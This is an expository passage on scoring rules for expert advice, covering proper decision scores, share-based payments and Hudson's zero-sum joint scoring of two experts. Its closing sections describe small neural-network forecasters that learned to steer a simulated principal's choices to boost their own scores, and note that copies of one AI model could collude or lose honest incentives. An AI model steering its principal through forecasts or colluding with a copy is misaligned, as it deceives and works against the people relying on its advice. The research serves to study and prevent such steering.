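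Suppose the director can launch one of two versions of the product. The safe version is certain to make a modest profit, and the risky version has an even chance of a large profit or none. Both have an expected utility of 0.5. She wants to know how risky her choice is, so she pays the expert the utility she obtains plus a tenth of the Brier score for his outcome prediction. He expects a payment of 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.60 if he recommends the safe version and 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 if he recommends the risky one.

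This does no harm when the two versions are equally good. But if the risky version's chance of a large profit is 54%, he expects only about 0.59 from recommending it, so he still recommends the safe one. His advice then costs the director 0.04 units of utility, or $400,000 on average.

The expert has an even stronger incentive to recommend predictable actions if the Brier score is his only pay. In an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer, the best action makes every outcome equally likely, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. With ten possible outcomes, the expert's expected score is 0.1 if he recommends the best action and 1 if he recommends the bad one.

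The first half of the general proof shows that honest experts must receive equal expected scores for recommending actions with equal expected utility. Suppose there is a single evidence value and utilities range from 0 to 1.

1. Use as a yardstick a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. Its expected utility is p.
2. Take any action with an expected utility of 0.5. Its honest expected score must be at least as high as the gamble's at p = 0.49. Otherwise an expert choosing between the two would recommend the gamble, which is worse. For the same reason, it can't be higher than the gamble's score at p = 0.51.
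3. The same argument works for 0.499 and 0.501, and for any closer pair. The gamble's honest expected score is a convex function of p, and a convex curve can't jump in the middle of its range. So the action's score must equal the gamble's score at p = 0.5.
4. Every other action with an expected utility of 0.5 must also earn that amount. Call it V.

The other half shows that the expert loses nothing by lying about the details. Suppose he recommends the risky version and believes it has an even chance of a large profit or none, but reports a 25% chance of a large profit, 50% of a modest one and 25% of none. The expected utility is still 0.5.

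1. The false forecast is an even mixture of the true forecasts for the risky and safe versions.
2. If the false forecast were true, reporting it would be honest and would earn V on average. That V is the average of two amounts: what the report would earn if the risky version's forecast were true, and what it would earn if the safe version's were true.
3. Neither amount can exceed V, because V is what an honest report would earn in each case and the score is proper. Two amounts that average V, with neither above V, must both equal V. So the expert expects V from his lie, just as he would from the truth.

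The same reasoning works for any false forecast with the right expected utility, as long as it gives some probability to every outcome the expert thinks possible. The proof excludes actions that are certain to bring the best or worst utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer also show that, apart from degenerate cases, the score must be the same for outcomes with the same utility. If the director doesn't care whether a $5 million profit comes from home sales or exports, she can't make the expert's pay depend on which it was.

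The condition about possible outcomes also lets her fine the expert if something happens that he called impossible. An honest expert never pays the fine, so the score stays proper. The fine gives him a reason to mention everything that might happen, but he still has no reason to get the probabilities right. He believes a launch after a pass has a 10% chance of no profit. He could report about 60% for a large profit, about 40% for a modest one and one in a billion for none, and expect the same pay.

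She could also accept a slightly improper score. If she reduces the Brier bonus from a tenth to a hundredth, the expert's taste for predictable outcomes can cost her at most about 0.007 units of utility, or $67,000. But the smaller bonus also gives him less reason to be accurate. At a thousand dollars a point, hiding a 5% chance of disaster by adding it to another outcome would cost him five cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their proof relies on the score being a single number. An expert who cared first about the principal's utility, and used a forecasting score only to break ties, could strictly prefer to report the whole distribution.

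### When more detail is available

In ordinary forecasting, a principal can get this kind of detail by asking for more numbers. No score can reward a forecaster for honestly reporting a variance alone. A certain large profit and a certain failure both have a variance of zero, so "zero" would have to be the best report under either belief. It would then also be the best report for an even mixture of them, whose variance is 0.25. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) counts how many numbers a forecaster needs to report for a given quantity. The variance needs two, and the mean and the mean of the squares are enough. For a launch after a pass these are 0.8 and 0.75, so the variance is 0.75 − 0.8² = 0.11.

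*Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, by Frongillo and Waggoner, describes a similar solution for expected shortfall, a risk measure used in bank regulation. A forecaster can be rewarded for reporting it together with a second measure, value at risk. Asking the expert to report more doesn't help with recommendations, because the expert also chooses which action's outcome he will forecast.

The limit also depends on the principal wanting to maximise expected utility. Chen and colleagues consider principals with other preferences and prove that a score can secure an honest recommendation only if some convex function of the outcome probabilities represents the principal's preferences. She therefore never prefers tossing a coin between two actions to taking the better one. If the function is strictly convex, she can also strictly reward a full forecast for the recommended action. Expected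 utility is linear in the probabilities, so it is convex but not strictly convex.

The score with a tenth of the Brier rule would therefore suit a director who valued predictability at that rate. Subtracting the variance from the expected utility also gives a convex function, so a director who ranked actions by this difference could reward her expert for the variance as well as the mean.

### Putting disaster into the utility function

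A director who maximises expected utility can't pay her expert to tell her the chance of disaster. She may feel this is an important loss, but the standard reply is that she can get good advice without knowing it. If she prefers the safe version to the risky one but has given them the same expected utility, she has assigned some outcome the wrong utility. Suppose that making no profit would bankrupt the firm. If she gives that outcome a utility of −1 instead of 0, the risky version's expected utility falls to 0 while the safe version's stays at 0.5. An expert whose pay rises with her utility will then recommend the safe version.

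This is correct, but hard for her to do. She must think of the disaster in advance, be able to tell whether it has happened by the time she settles the expert's pay, and decide how bad it would be compared with ordinary gains and losses. Suppose the risky version now has a 1% chance of injuring customers and being recalled, and is otherwise worth 0.6 on average. If she gives a recall a utility of −5, the risky version is worth 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.01 × 5 = 0.544, and the expert should recommend it over the safe version, which is worth 0.5. At −10 the risky version is worth 0.494, and he should recommend the safe one. The recommendation changes at about −9.4, and few people could say with confidence whether the utility of an injury to their customers is above or below that.

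She can't tell from the expected utility, even if it is correct, how much insurance to buy. To decide that, she could ask someone with no say in the decision to forecast the chosen action's outcomes, and pay him by an ordinary proper score.

One argument for asking for full forecasts is that a principal who reads them might notice a danger she had forgotten to include in her utility function. That works only if the danger has its own column on the form. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, show how much can depend on the columns. In their example, a principal has to decide whether to keep her old software or deploy a new system:

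| | Exceeds target | Meets target | Minor failure | Major failure | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 10 | 9 | 5 | 0 | |
| Keep | 5% | 65% | 25% | 5% | 7.60 |
| Deploy | 45% | 30% | 5% | 20% | 7.45 |

With all four columns, she keeps the old software. Suppose the form instead has one column for meeting or exceeding the target and another for any failure, and she treats the outcomes within each column as equally likely. Keeping then appears to be worth 7.40 and deploying 7.75, so she deploys the system with the 20% chance of a major failure, even though every number on the shorter form is accurate.

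Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can reliably reward a single expert for choosing the columns well, although he is the natural person to choose them because he knows which distinctions matter. The crudest form is sometimes good enough, so it must earn the top score in those cases. But the expert could then use it in every case, and the principal would never see what it left out. Hudson and colleagues do find schemes that work with two experts, in which the second earns a reward for adding a distinction that changes the decision.

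### Three things called evidence

On the launch form, "evidence" means the test result, which the director sees for herself and can check against the expert's prediction.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also count what other experts report as evidence. Suppose the director hires an engineer and a market analyst. The analyst's form could list the engineer's possible findings in place of the test results, with a probability and a recommendation for each. The director would then learn the evidence from the engineer, whom she is also paying, so the reliability of the analyst's score would depend on the engineer's honesty.

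In everyday speech, evidence more often means the documents and reasons an expert submits to support his view. The director can learn things from these that she can't learn from his probabilities. For example, two experts who both report 70% may have read the same memo. If they relied on separate information, their agreement should make her more confident. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) models this problem of overlapping information. Each expert in turn gives a supervisor his belief and his reasons for it, the supervisor then makes a forecast, and the expert is paid according to how much he improved that forecast. Writing out reasons takes effort, and an expert could move the forecast just as much with a bare number, so the supervisor has to commit in advance to ignoring any report without reasons.

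An expert can also mislead by leaving out evidence that doesn't suit him or by making evidence up. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate problems. Its payment scheme limits what a trader can gain by withholding genuine items. It relies on checking to address fabrication. A language model is the default judge, and traders can stake money to dispute its verdicts.

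The director shouldn't use a document from the expert in place of the test result on his form. If she scored him on predicting what his own memo would say, he could predict it with certainty and get the full Brier score of 1. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes, as a general rule for paid advice, that a report may influence the principal's decision but should not influence the result against which she scores its author. The director can let the memo change her mind about the launch, as long as she scores the expert on a test that he didn't run.

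## Computing the score from the observed evidence and outcome

The easiest way to pay for a recommendation is to give the expert a percentage of the profit, as Chen and colleagues suggest for their energy company. The expert then shares the company's interest in profit, so the company doesn't need to choose at random.

Suppose the expert in the launch case gives the product a 60% chance of passing. He still thinks launching is worth 0.8 and delaying 0.5 after a pass, and launching 0.2 and delaying 0.4 after a fail. The best plan is to launch after a pass and delay after a fail, which has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, or $6.4 million. With a 1% share, he expects $64,000 if he recommends that plan and $56,000 if he recommends launching whatever the result.

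The share is a special case of a general construction by Chen and colleagues, which starts from the convex function of the outcome probabilities that represents the principal's preferences. If this function has a tangent at every point, it can serve as the curve G in the tangent formula for proper scores, and the resulting score secures an honest recommendation. The expert's expected score for an action, if he reports honestly, equals the function's value for that action, so he ranks the actions as the principal does. If the principal maximises expected utility, the function is linear and has the same tangent everywhere. The score is then the utility of the outcome, whatever the expert forecasts, which makes it a share.

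Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, ask how large the share should be if the expert has to do research first. Suppose a study would cost the expert c and raise the director's expected profit by v, and the expert receives a fraction α of that gain. He does the study if αv is more than c. The director then pays αv − c more than if she had ordered the study at cost, a loss of at most αv. If he doesn't do it, she misses a net gain of v − c, which is at most (1 − α)v. She doesn't know c, so she minimises her largest possible loss by offering a share of one half. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no other payment scheme has a better worst case, and that with n experts each should get 1/(n + 1). Half the gain is a lot to pay for advice, but a director who knows that the study is cheap can offer much less.

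### Selling shares at rising prices

An expert with a fixed share has no reason to forecast accurately. But if the director sells him shares, she can learn what he thinks they are worth from how many he buys.

Suppose the director has already told him that the product passed, so there is no evidence left to predict. She offers him up to 100 shares, each of which pays $1,000 after a large profit, $500 after a modest one and nothing otherwise. The first share costs $10, the second $20, and so on up to $1,000 for the hundredth. If he recommends launching, each share has an expected payout of $800. He expects to gain on each of the first 79, break even on the 80th and lose on any more. When he stops buying, she can infer that he values launching at about 0.8. He has paid $32,400 for 80 shares with an expected payout of $64,000, so his expected gain is $31,600. If he had recommended delaying,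 he would have bought 50 shares and expected to gain $12,250.

The director must charge the same prices for shares whichever action the expert recommends. If the director charged a quarter as much after a recommendation to delay, the expert would recommend delaying, buy all 100 shares and expect to gain $37,375.

Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides on economic experiments, describes an equivalent scheme in which nobody buys anything. The expert gets a list with 100 rows. In each row he chooses between one share and a fixed payment, which rises from $10 in the first row to $1,000 in the last. The director then draws a row at random and gives him what he chose there. He should switch from the share to the cash at $800, because switching anywhere else would leave him with the worse option in some rows. (Healy's version pays in chances of winning a prize instead of dollars.)

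With fractional shares, the arithmetic is simpler. Let the price of the next sliver of a share equal the number of shares he already has. Buying m shares then costs ½m² in total, and if y is the utility the principal obtains, his score is

m·y − ½m².

If the expected utility of the expert's recommended action is U, his expected score is mU − ½m², which equals ½U² − ½(m − U)². He does best by reporting m = U, which gives him an expected score of ½U², so he also wants U to be as high as possible. Doubling this score gives the rule that Othman and Sandholm found for the case with two outcomes and no evidence to predict.

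The score also equals ½y² − ½(y − m)². The second term penalizes squared error, and the first removes that penalty's bias towards actions with predictable outcomes.

### Why the score must be linear in utility

Once the expert has made his report, the score m·y − ½m² rises linearly with y. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper decision scoring rule is linear in y in this way, apart from degenerate cases. The proof uses their earlier result that honest experts must expect equal scores for actions with equal expected utility.

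Take an expert who reports that launching after a pass is worth 0.8, and let s(y) be his score if the product passes and the utility is y. Two of the beliefs that would make his report honest are

- a 60% chance of a large profit and a 40% chance of a modest one,
- an 80% chance of a large profit and a 20% chance of none.

The expected scores must be equal, so 0.6 s(1) + 0.4 s(0.5) = 0.8 s(1) + 0.2 s(0). Subtracting 0.6 s(1) from both sides and dividing by 0.4 gives s(0.5) = ½s(1) + ½s(0). The score for a modest profit is therefore halfway between s(0) and s(1). The same argument works for any other utility level.

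The slope of the line is the number of shares the expert holds. It can depend on his report and on the test result, but it can't be negative. If it were, an expert for whom that report was honest could raise his expected score by keeping the same numbers and recommending a worse action.

This rules out many common bonus schemes. If the director pays a bonus only for a large profit, the expert should recommend launching even after a fail, because launching has a 10% chance of a large profit and delaying has none. If she pays the bonus for any profit, he has no reason to prefer launching after a pass, since both actions have a 90% chance of earning it. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of pay in proportion to the exponential of the utility, which makes the expert favor risk too much. He would recommend an action with a 38% chance of a large profit and a 62% chance of none over one with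 a guaranteed modest profit.

### The full rule for a plan

Usually the expert doesn't know the test result when he reports, so the director needs a score for his whole plan. For each result, she can sell him a share that pays the utility she obtains if that result occurs and nothing otherwise. He values each share at its Arrow–Debreu mean µ(e), which is his probability Q(e) for the result e times the expected utility of the action he recommends for it. His means are now 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for a pass and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for a fail.

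She can also sell him securities that pay 1 if a particular result occurs, however the project turns out. They are worth 0.6 for a pass and 0.4 for a fail. If the price of each of the four assets starts at zero and rises with the quantity he buys, he will buy 0.6 and 0.4 of the securities and 0.48 and 0.16 of the shares. This gives the simplest rule that Oesterheld and Conitzer found for rewarding the recommendations, the evidence prediction and the means together:

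s = Q(e) + µ(e)·y − ½ Σ [Q(e′)² + µ(e′)²].

Here e is the test result that the director observes, y is the utility she obtains, and Q and µ are the numbers the expert reported. The sum runs over all possible results e′. The first two terms are what the expert's assets pay, and the last is what he paid for them. The terms that contain only Q are half the Brier reward for the evidence prediction.

To show why the rule is proper, we write Q̂ and µ̂ for what the expert reports, and Q and µ for what he believes, given the actions he has recommended.

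1. For each result e, the first term pays Q̂(e) with probability Q(e), so it adds Q̂(e)Q(e) to his expected score.
2. The second term pays µ̂(e)·y, also with probability Q(e). Since Q(e) times the expected utility is µ(e), it adds µ̂(e)µ(e).
3. His expected score is therefore Σ [Q̂(e)Q(e) + µ̂(e)µ(e)] − ½ Σ [Q̂(e)² + µ̂(e)²].
4. Completing the squares turns this into ½ Σ [Q(e)² + µ(e)²] − ½ Σ [(Q̂(e) − Q(e))² + (µ̂(e) − µ(e))²].

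The second sum in step 4 is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if the expert reports every number honestly. His recommendations affect the first sum through µ(e). As long as utilities are never negative, recommending a better action raises µ(e) and his expected score, so he recommends the best action for every result he thinks possible.

In the worked case, his assets cost ½ × (0.36 + 0.16 + 0.2304 + 0.0256) = 0.388, and his possible scores are:

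| Test result | Large profit (y = 1) | Modest profit (y = 0.5) | No profit (y = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.692 | 0.452 | 0.212 |
| Fail | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.012 |

For example, a pass followed by a large profit pays 0.6 + 0.48 − 0.388 = 0.692. If he is honest, his expected score is 0.596 after a pass and 0.076 after a fail, which averages 0.388. Each kind of dishonesty lowers it:

| What he does | Expected score | Loss |
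|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.3880 | none |
| Recommends launching after a fail, with µ(fail) = 0.08 | 0.3784 | 0.0096 |
| Claims µ(pass) = 0.60 | 0.3808 | 0.0072 |
| Reports Q = (0.8, 0.2) | 0.3480 | 0.0400 |

In the second row he is honest about how badly a launch after a fail would go. If he recommended the launch and still claimed 0.16, his expected score would be only 0.3752. The last row assumes he does not change the Arrow–Debreu means. The director would then divide 0.48 by 0.8 and wrongly conclude that launching after a pass is worth 0.6. If he also changed the means to hide this, his expected score would fall to 0.332.

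The rule fails if utilities can be negative. Suppose that after a fail, launching is worth −0.8 and delaying −0.2. The Arrow–Debreu means are −0.32 and −0.08, and since the rule squares them, the expert expects a higher score from recommending the launch, in effect betting against the project. The director can prevent this by adding a constant to every utility so that the worst possible outcome is worth zero. With 1 added to each, launching is worth 0.2 and delaying 0.8, and the expert recommends delaying.

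### All the proper rules

Price schedules other than this one also work. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe them all with a version of the theorem about convex curves. Let b be the list of everything the expert believes that matters for his score, meaning Q(e) and µ(e) for each result, and let r be the list he reports. A decision scoring rule is proper if and only if his expected score has the form

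F(r) + f(r) · (b − r),

where F is convex, f is a subgradient of F, and the entries of f that multiply the means are never negative. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

A subgradient of F is the slope of a line, or of a plane in higher dimensions, that touches F at a point and never rises above F. Where F is smooth, the subgradient is the ordinary slope, and at a sharp corner there are many subgradients. If f(r) is a subgradient at r, then F(b) ≥ F(r) + f(r) · (b − r) for every b. The left side is the expert's expected score when he honestly reports his belief b, and the right side is his expected score when he reports r instead, so the inequality means that lying never raises his expected score. Conversely, if we start from a proper rule and define F as the expected score from honest reporting, the inequality follows from properness.

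The proof depends on the expected score being linear in b, so Oesterheld and Conitzer ask for the Arrow–Debreu mean instead of the plain expected utility. A share that pays only after a pass is worth 0.6 × 0.8, the product of two beliefs. If he reported the two beliefs separately, the expected score would not be linear in them.

Frongillo and Kash (2012), in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, had already proved the theorem for any payment that is a linear function of what a person privately knows, plus a constant. The theorem therefore covers the sale of goods as well as forecasts. When a buyer reports how much he values something, F is his expected gain from the sale and its slope is the quantity he gets. Selling shares to an expert is both a sale and a way to get a forecast.

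The entries of f are the quantities the expert buys, and F determines their prices. For the simple rule, F is half the sum of the squares, so f(r) = r and he buys the quantities he reports. If F is a constant times the sum of the means, he gets a fixed number of free shares whatever he reports. F can also have a corner. Suppose the director tells the expert the test result, then offers him 100 shares at $500 each, all or nothing. He buys them if he values his recommended action at more than 0.5, so she learns whether his value is above 0.5. But if the test was a fail, neither action is worth that much, so he buys nothing and has no reason to care whether she launches or delays.

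With only one kind of share, any price schedule works if the price never falls as the expert buys more. With several kinds of asset, the prices must also be consistent with each other, a condition called cyclic monotonicity. If he makes a series of small trades, in any order, and ends with what he started with, their net cost must be zero. The price of a bundle therefore depends only on what is in it. If two reports led to the same bundle at different prices, he would always choose the cheaper report, whatever he believed.

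### Strengthening weak incentives

At a thousand dollars a point, an expert who wrongly recommends launching after a fail loses only $9.60 on average under the simple rule, while his advice costs the director $800,000. She could scale up all his payments, or she could strengthen one incentive at a time by adding another proper rule. The sum of two proper rules is proper because an honest report gives the expert the highest expected score under each. If either rule is strict about some part of the report, the sum is too. *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (2023) notes that for ordinary forecasts, adding even a tiny multiple of a strictly proper rule to a proper one produces a strictly proper rule.

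The director can add a free share of the profit to the expert's pay, giving him an extra c·y. The bad recommendation then costs him a further 0.08c. With c = 1, which is only 0.01% of the profit, his loss from the bad recommendation rises from $9.60 to $89.60, and his expected pay rises from $388 to $1,028. She can also give him extra shares that pay only after a fail, provided she fixes the number before he reports.

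Free shares do nothing to make his numbers more accurate, and under the simple rule this incentive is very weak for unlikely evidence. Suppose a test result has probability q, and the expert overstates the expected utility of the recommended action by δ. His Arrow–Debreu mean is then wrong by qδ, which costs him

½(qδ)² = ½q²δ².

A low probability reduces his loss twice, because he buys few shares in an unlikely result and those shares seldom pay. If a safety defect has a 1% chance of showing up in the test, an error of 0.3 costs him 0.0000045 points, or less than half a cent.

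The director can do better by asking for the expected utility itself, m(e), and scoring it only if e occurs:

m(e)·y − ½m(e)².

If his true value is m and he reports m + δ, his expected score from this part is

q[(m + δ)m − ½(m + δ)²] = ½qm² − ½qδ².

The loss is now ½qδ², larger by a factor of 1/q. For the safety defect, it is 45 cents. The incentive to recommend the right action grows by the same factor, so he loses 0.024 instead of 0.0096 for a wrong launch after a fail. This score still belongs to the family in the theorem, with F equal to half the sum of µ(e)²/Q(e). The director can keep the incentive for the evidence prediction by adding half the Brier reward to this score. An honest expert would then expect 0.484 in the worked case.

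One factor of q remains, because she can check what he said about a result only if it occurs. She could roughly cancel it by multiplying the score for a safety defect by 100, which would raise his expected loss to $45, but he could then gain or lose up to $50,000 if the defect appeared. She must choose the multiplier herself before he reports, because if she divided by his stated probability, he could double the payment by halving that probability. A principal who chose at random could divide by a probability because she had set it herself.

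She can also sell most of the shares at prices near the value that would change her mind, such as 0.7 if a rival has offered $7 million for the product after a pass. The choice of curve matters even more if the expert has to work for his information. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) looks for the proper score that most increases a forecaster's pay when he makes an effort, and finds that the quadratic rule can be far from the best.

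Rewarding accuracy can also lead the expert to seek the wrong information. Suppose after a pass he has time for one of two studies. The first would tell him whether launching is worth 1.0 or 0.6, with equal chances. The director should launch in either case, so she gains nothing from this study. The second would tell him whether delaying is worth 0.82 or 0.18, again with equal chances. If the answer is 0.82 she should delay, so this study raises her expected utility by 0.01, or $100,000. Under m·y − ½m², the first study raises his expected score by 0.020 and the second by only 0.008, so he chooses the first. Oesterheld and Conitzer report that fixed shares are the only payment for honest recommendations that never has this effect. A director who relies on the expert to decide what to investigate should therefore pay him mostly in fixed shares, and use the price schedule only as much as she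 needs to learn the numbers.

### What the principal has to be able to observe

The formula needs a number for y, so the director must be able to measure how well the project went by the time she pays the expert. Random errors in the measurement do no harm if they average zero whichever action she takes, because the score is linear in y. But errors that favour one action can lead the expert to recommend the wrong one. Suppose her accounts leave out the cost of repairs, which makes a launch after a fail look 0.25 better than it is. The expert then expects a measured utility of 0.45 from launching and 0.40 from delaying, so he recommends launching. Della Penna connects such problems to an older economic literature on performance measures, which predicts that people will maximise the measure instead of what it stands for.

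The expert should also be unable to influence the evidence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes an assumption in McCarthy's 1956 paper that neither the forecaster nor the principal can influence the predicted event. Suppose our expert can rig the reliability test so that the product always passes. A pass then gives the director no information, and launching is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 on average. The expert can predict a pass with certainty, recommend launching and honestly report that it is worth 0.56. Under the simple rule, he expects a score of ½ × (1 + 0.56²), or about 0.657, instead of 0.388, while the director's expected utility falls from 0.64 to 0.56.

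Free shares would make him bear some of this loss, but he would need more than 3.36 of them to make rigging the test unprofitable. Multiplying the whole score wouldn't help, because it would increase his gain from cheating along with his gain from honesty. Della Penna proves more generally that higher stakes can outweigh an adviser's outside interest in the decision, but can't make up for his influence over the result the principal scores him against.

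The director may also be tempted to lie, because she sees the test result in private and pays less for some results than for others. If the product passes, she could report that it failed. But to make the lie believable, she would have to follow the expert's recommendation to delay after a fail, which would cost $3 million on average and save her only a few hundred dollars.

The director has much less to lose by lying if two results lead to the same action. Suppose the test distinguishes a high pass from a bare pass, the expert gives them probabilities of 40% and 20%, and launching is worth 0.8 after either. After a high pass and a large profit, the director can save 0.36 points, or $360, by reporting a bare pass. If the expert expects her to do this, he will overstate the chance of a bare pass. She could also save $480 in the original case by hiding a large profit after a pass.

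In *Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information*, Bester and Münster (2013) study this problem for an employer who privately observes how well a worker has done and can save on wages by reporting a bad result. In one solution, which they credit to MacLeod, the employer pays out the same total whatever she reports, and a third party gets whatever the worker doesn't. The director could do this by adding 1 to the expert's score, so that it runs from 0 to 2, and setting aside $2,000. An honest expert would expect to receive $1,388 of this, and a charity would get the other $612. The director would no longer save anything by lying, although she and the expert could still agree to report a higher score and split the extra money.

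Bester and Münster find that it is usually cheaper to commit the employer to ending the project after a bad report, because she loses more by ending it if the worker has done well. The recommendation to delay after a fail protects the expert in much the same way. They also show that a public signal of performance helps keep the employer honest, even if it is less accurate than her own information and the wage doesn't depend on it. The director's most direct solution would be to have the laboratory send a sealed copy of the test result to an auditor, who would open it when the expert's pay is due. The result would stay confidential until she had acted, and the expert wouldn't have to rely on her account of it.

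## Scoring two experts against each other

With the scores for a single expert, the principal has to put a number on her utility before she can pay him, and she can't reward him for forecasting anything about the recommended action beyond its expected utility. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* avoids both limits by using two experts. Each forecasts the outcome of every action, the principal takes the action she likes best, and each expert receives his own score for that action minus the other's.

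*Joint Scoring Rules* gives an example from intensive care. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying, which extra care would cut to 20%. An expert scored alone by the Brier rule expects an honest forecast to score 0.82 if these patients go without the care and 0.68 if they get it. He therefore does best to claim that the care is harmful, so that the hospital withholds it.

### Why steering no longer pays

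Let S be any strictly proper score, and let P₁(a) and P₂(a) be the two experts' forecasts for action a. If the principal takes a and sees outcome ω, the first expert receives

S(P₁(a), ω) − S(P₂(a), ω),

and the second receives the same amount with the opposite sign. The two payments add up to zero whatever she does and whatever happens. With more than two experts, each receives his own score minus the average of the others', and the total is still zero.

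Under the Brier rule, an expert's expected score is the sum of the squared true probabilities minus the sum of his squared errors. The first sum measures how predictable the action is, and it gives an expert who is scored alone a reason to steer toward more predictable actions. Subtracting one expert's score from the other's cancels this sum, because it is the same for both. The first expert's expected net score is then the second expert's total squared error minus his own.

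Suppose the director has told both experts that the product passed its test. Launching then has a 70% chance of a large profit, 20% of a modest one and 10% of none. For delaying, the chances are 10%, 80% and 10%. A single expert with an honest forecast would expect 0.54 if she launched and 0.66 if she delayed, so he would like her to delay. Two honest experts expect zero in either case. The table shows what happens if they lie and she believes the more favourable forecast for each action:

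| What the experts report | She | First expert expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | launches | 0 |
| The first says launching has a 10% chance of a large profit and 70% of none | launches | −0.72 |
| The first says delaying has a 90% chance of a large profit and 10% of a modest one | delays | −1.14 |
| Both tell the lie about launching | delays | 0 |

Each expert has a reason to break the apparently successful conspiracy in the last row. If the second expert reports honestly on launching, the director launches, and the second expert expects to take 0.72 from the first expert.

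Hudson uses this kind of argument to prove that the scheme works in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which neither expert could do better by changing his own report alone:

1. Either expert can guarantee himself a score of zero by copying the other. Since the scores add up to zero, both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium.
2. Suppose the director takes a worse action because someone has overrated it. If only one expert overrated it, he expects to lose. If both did, either could correct his own forecast without changing her choice, because the other's inflated forecast would still decide it. He would then expect to gain.
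3. Suppose she passes over the best action because both experts have underrated it. Either could report it honestly, see her take it and expect to gain.

None of these situations can be an equilibrium. So in equilibrium, the principal takes the action she would choose if she knew all the true probabilities, and both experts give the correct probability of every outcome of that action. Hudson also proves that a symmetric score, which treats all outcomes alike, can guarantee this only if it has this zero-sum form, apart from an added amount that the expert's own report can't affect.

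The guarantee is weaker for the actions the director doesn't take. An expert never does worse by being honest, but some errors may survive. Suppose the second expert says that delaying is certain to make no profit, a squared error of 1.46. The first expert could then say that delaying has a 61% chance of a large profit and a 39% chance of a modest one. That forecast is just good enough to make the director delay, and its squared error is only 0.44, so the first expert would expect to gain the difference, 1.02. The threat of such a reply deters the second expert from lying so badly. If he had reported chances of 30%, 50% and 20%, his squared error would be 0.14, and any exaggeration large enough to change the director's decision would have a larger error than that. The nearer an action is to being the best, the smaller the errors about it that can survive.

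### When the forecasts differ

The director in the table used the rule that *Joint Scoring Rules* calls optimistic-max. She believes the more favourable forecast for each action, then takes the action that looks best on those forecasts. The rule works with any number of experts, but she may find it hard to follow. If one expert says launching is worth 0.8 and the other says 0.2, she has to act as if she had heard only the first.

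Averaging the forecasts seems more natural, and this mean-max rule works with two experts as long as her preferences satisfy independence. This means that if she prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble must not reverse her preference. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies independence.

With more experts, averaging can leave one honest expert unable to change the decision maker's mind. Suppose four experts all say that launching is certain to make nothing, and forecast delaying honestly. If one of them deviates, his strongest move is to claim that launching is certain to make a large profit and delaying is certain to make none. Launching then averages 0.25 and delaying 0.375, so she still delays and the lies about launching go untested. With two experts, the same claims would give averages of 0.5 and 0.25, and she would launch. The larger group needs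 either a coalition willing to expose the lie or a small chance that she will leave a randomly chosen expert out of the average. Picking one expert at random and following his forecasts would also work, for a group of any size.

A stricter rule gives the experts a reason to be honest about every action. If they disagree about any actions, the director takes one of those, whatever its merits. In equilibrium they never disagree, so she takes the best action. But if one expert says 70% and the other says 70.1% about a terrible action, she has to take it. Hudson acknowledges that even slight errors would ruin this rule.

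Choosing at random is a safer way to get honest forecasts for more actions. Chen and colleagues' remedy for a single expert requires the director to give every action, however bad, some chance of being chosen. With two experts, she can randomise among only the actions she would be willing to take if she knew the truth. The experts then have a strict incentive to forecast honestly for all of these actions, and she doesn't have to divide their scores by the probabilities of choosing them.

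The list of actions can be long, because "launch" may cover many different launches and an expert could steer her among them. She can divide the list in half, ask what will happen if she goes on to choose from each half, and repeat with the better half. This takes about ten comparisons for a thousand options.

### A test with small neural networks

Hudson tested the scheme on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, given eight variables describing the situation. Another network, with random settings, supplied the true probabilities. A simulated principal with random utilities usually took the actions that looked best. Training adjusted each forecaster to improve its score, including by influencing her choice with its forecasts, so it directly rewarded steering.

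The networks that trained alone learned to steer the principal's choice of action. They became the most accurate about whichever action she took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. Her utility stopped improving at about the same time. Networks trained under the joint score improved on both measures of accuracy, and her utility continued to rise. In one version, each network competed against an exact copy of itself. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. The two versions performed about equally well, and both differed significantly from the networks that trained alone.

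In a second experiment, Hudson started with a network that had already learned to steer. Competition between slightly different forecasts eliminated this behavior faster and more completely than just removing the reward for it. The results also held with averaged forecasts, the Brier rule or more than two forecasters. They show that ordinary training can reach the honest equilibrium in a tiny artificial problem, but not what a forecaster would do if it could reason about the scheme.

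### Equal knowledge, rivalry and equilibrium

The proof assumes that both experts know the true probabilities, or at least share the same beliefs. If one knows more about some action, he wants the director to take it, as a trader in Hanson's markets does. Suppose the second expert honestly but wrongly believes that delaying has a 10% chance of a large profit, 10% of a modest one and 80% of none. The first can then repeat his exaggerated claim about delaying and expect to gain 0.54, while the director loses $3 million on average. Two copies of one AI model come closest to meeting the assumption, which is a strong one for two human consultants. The version with slightly different forecasts suggests that small differences do little harm.

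The scheme also depends on the experts remaining rivals. They can't conspire to raise their joint pay, because it is always zero. But if they both hold shares in a competitor, they could agree to disparage the launch, and neither would lose anything. At a thousand dollars a point, the first to break the agreement would expect to gain $720 in the example, which may be much less than the shares are worth to him. If the experts are copies of an AI model and each predicts that the other's report will match its own, each will predict a score of zero for any report and have no incentive to be honest. The scheme therefore needs a model that treats the other copy's report as fixed.

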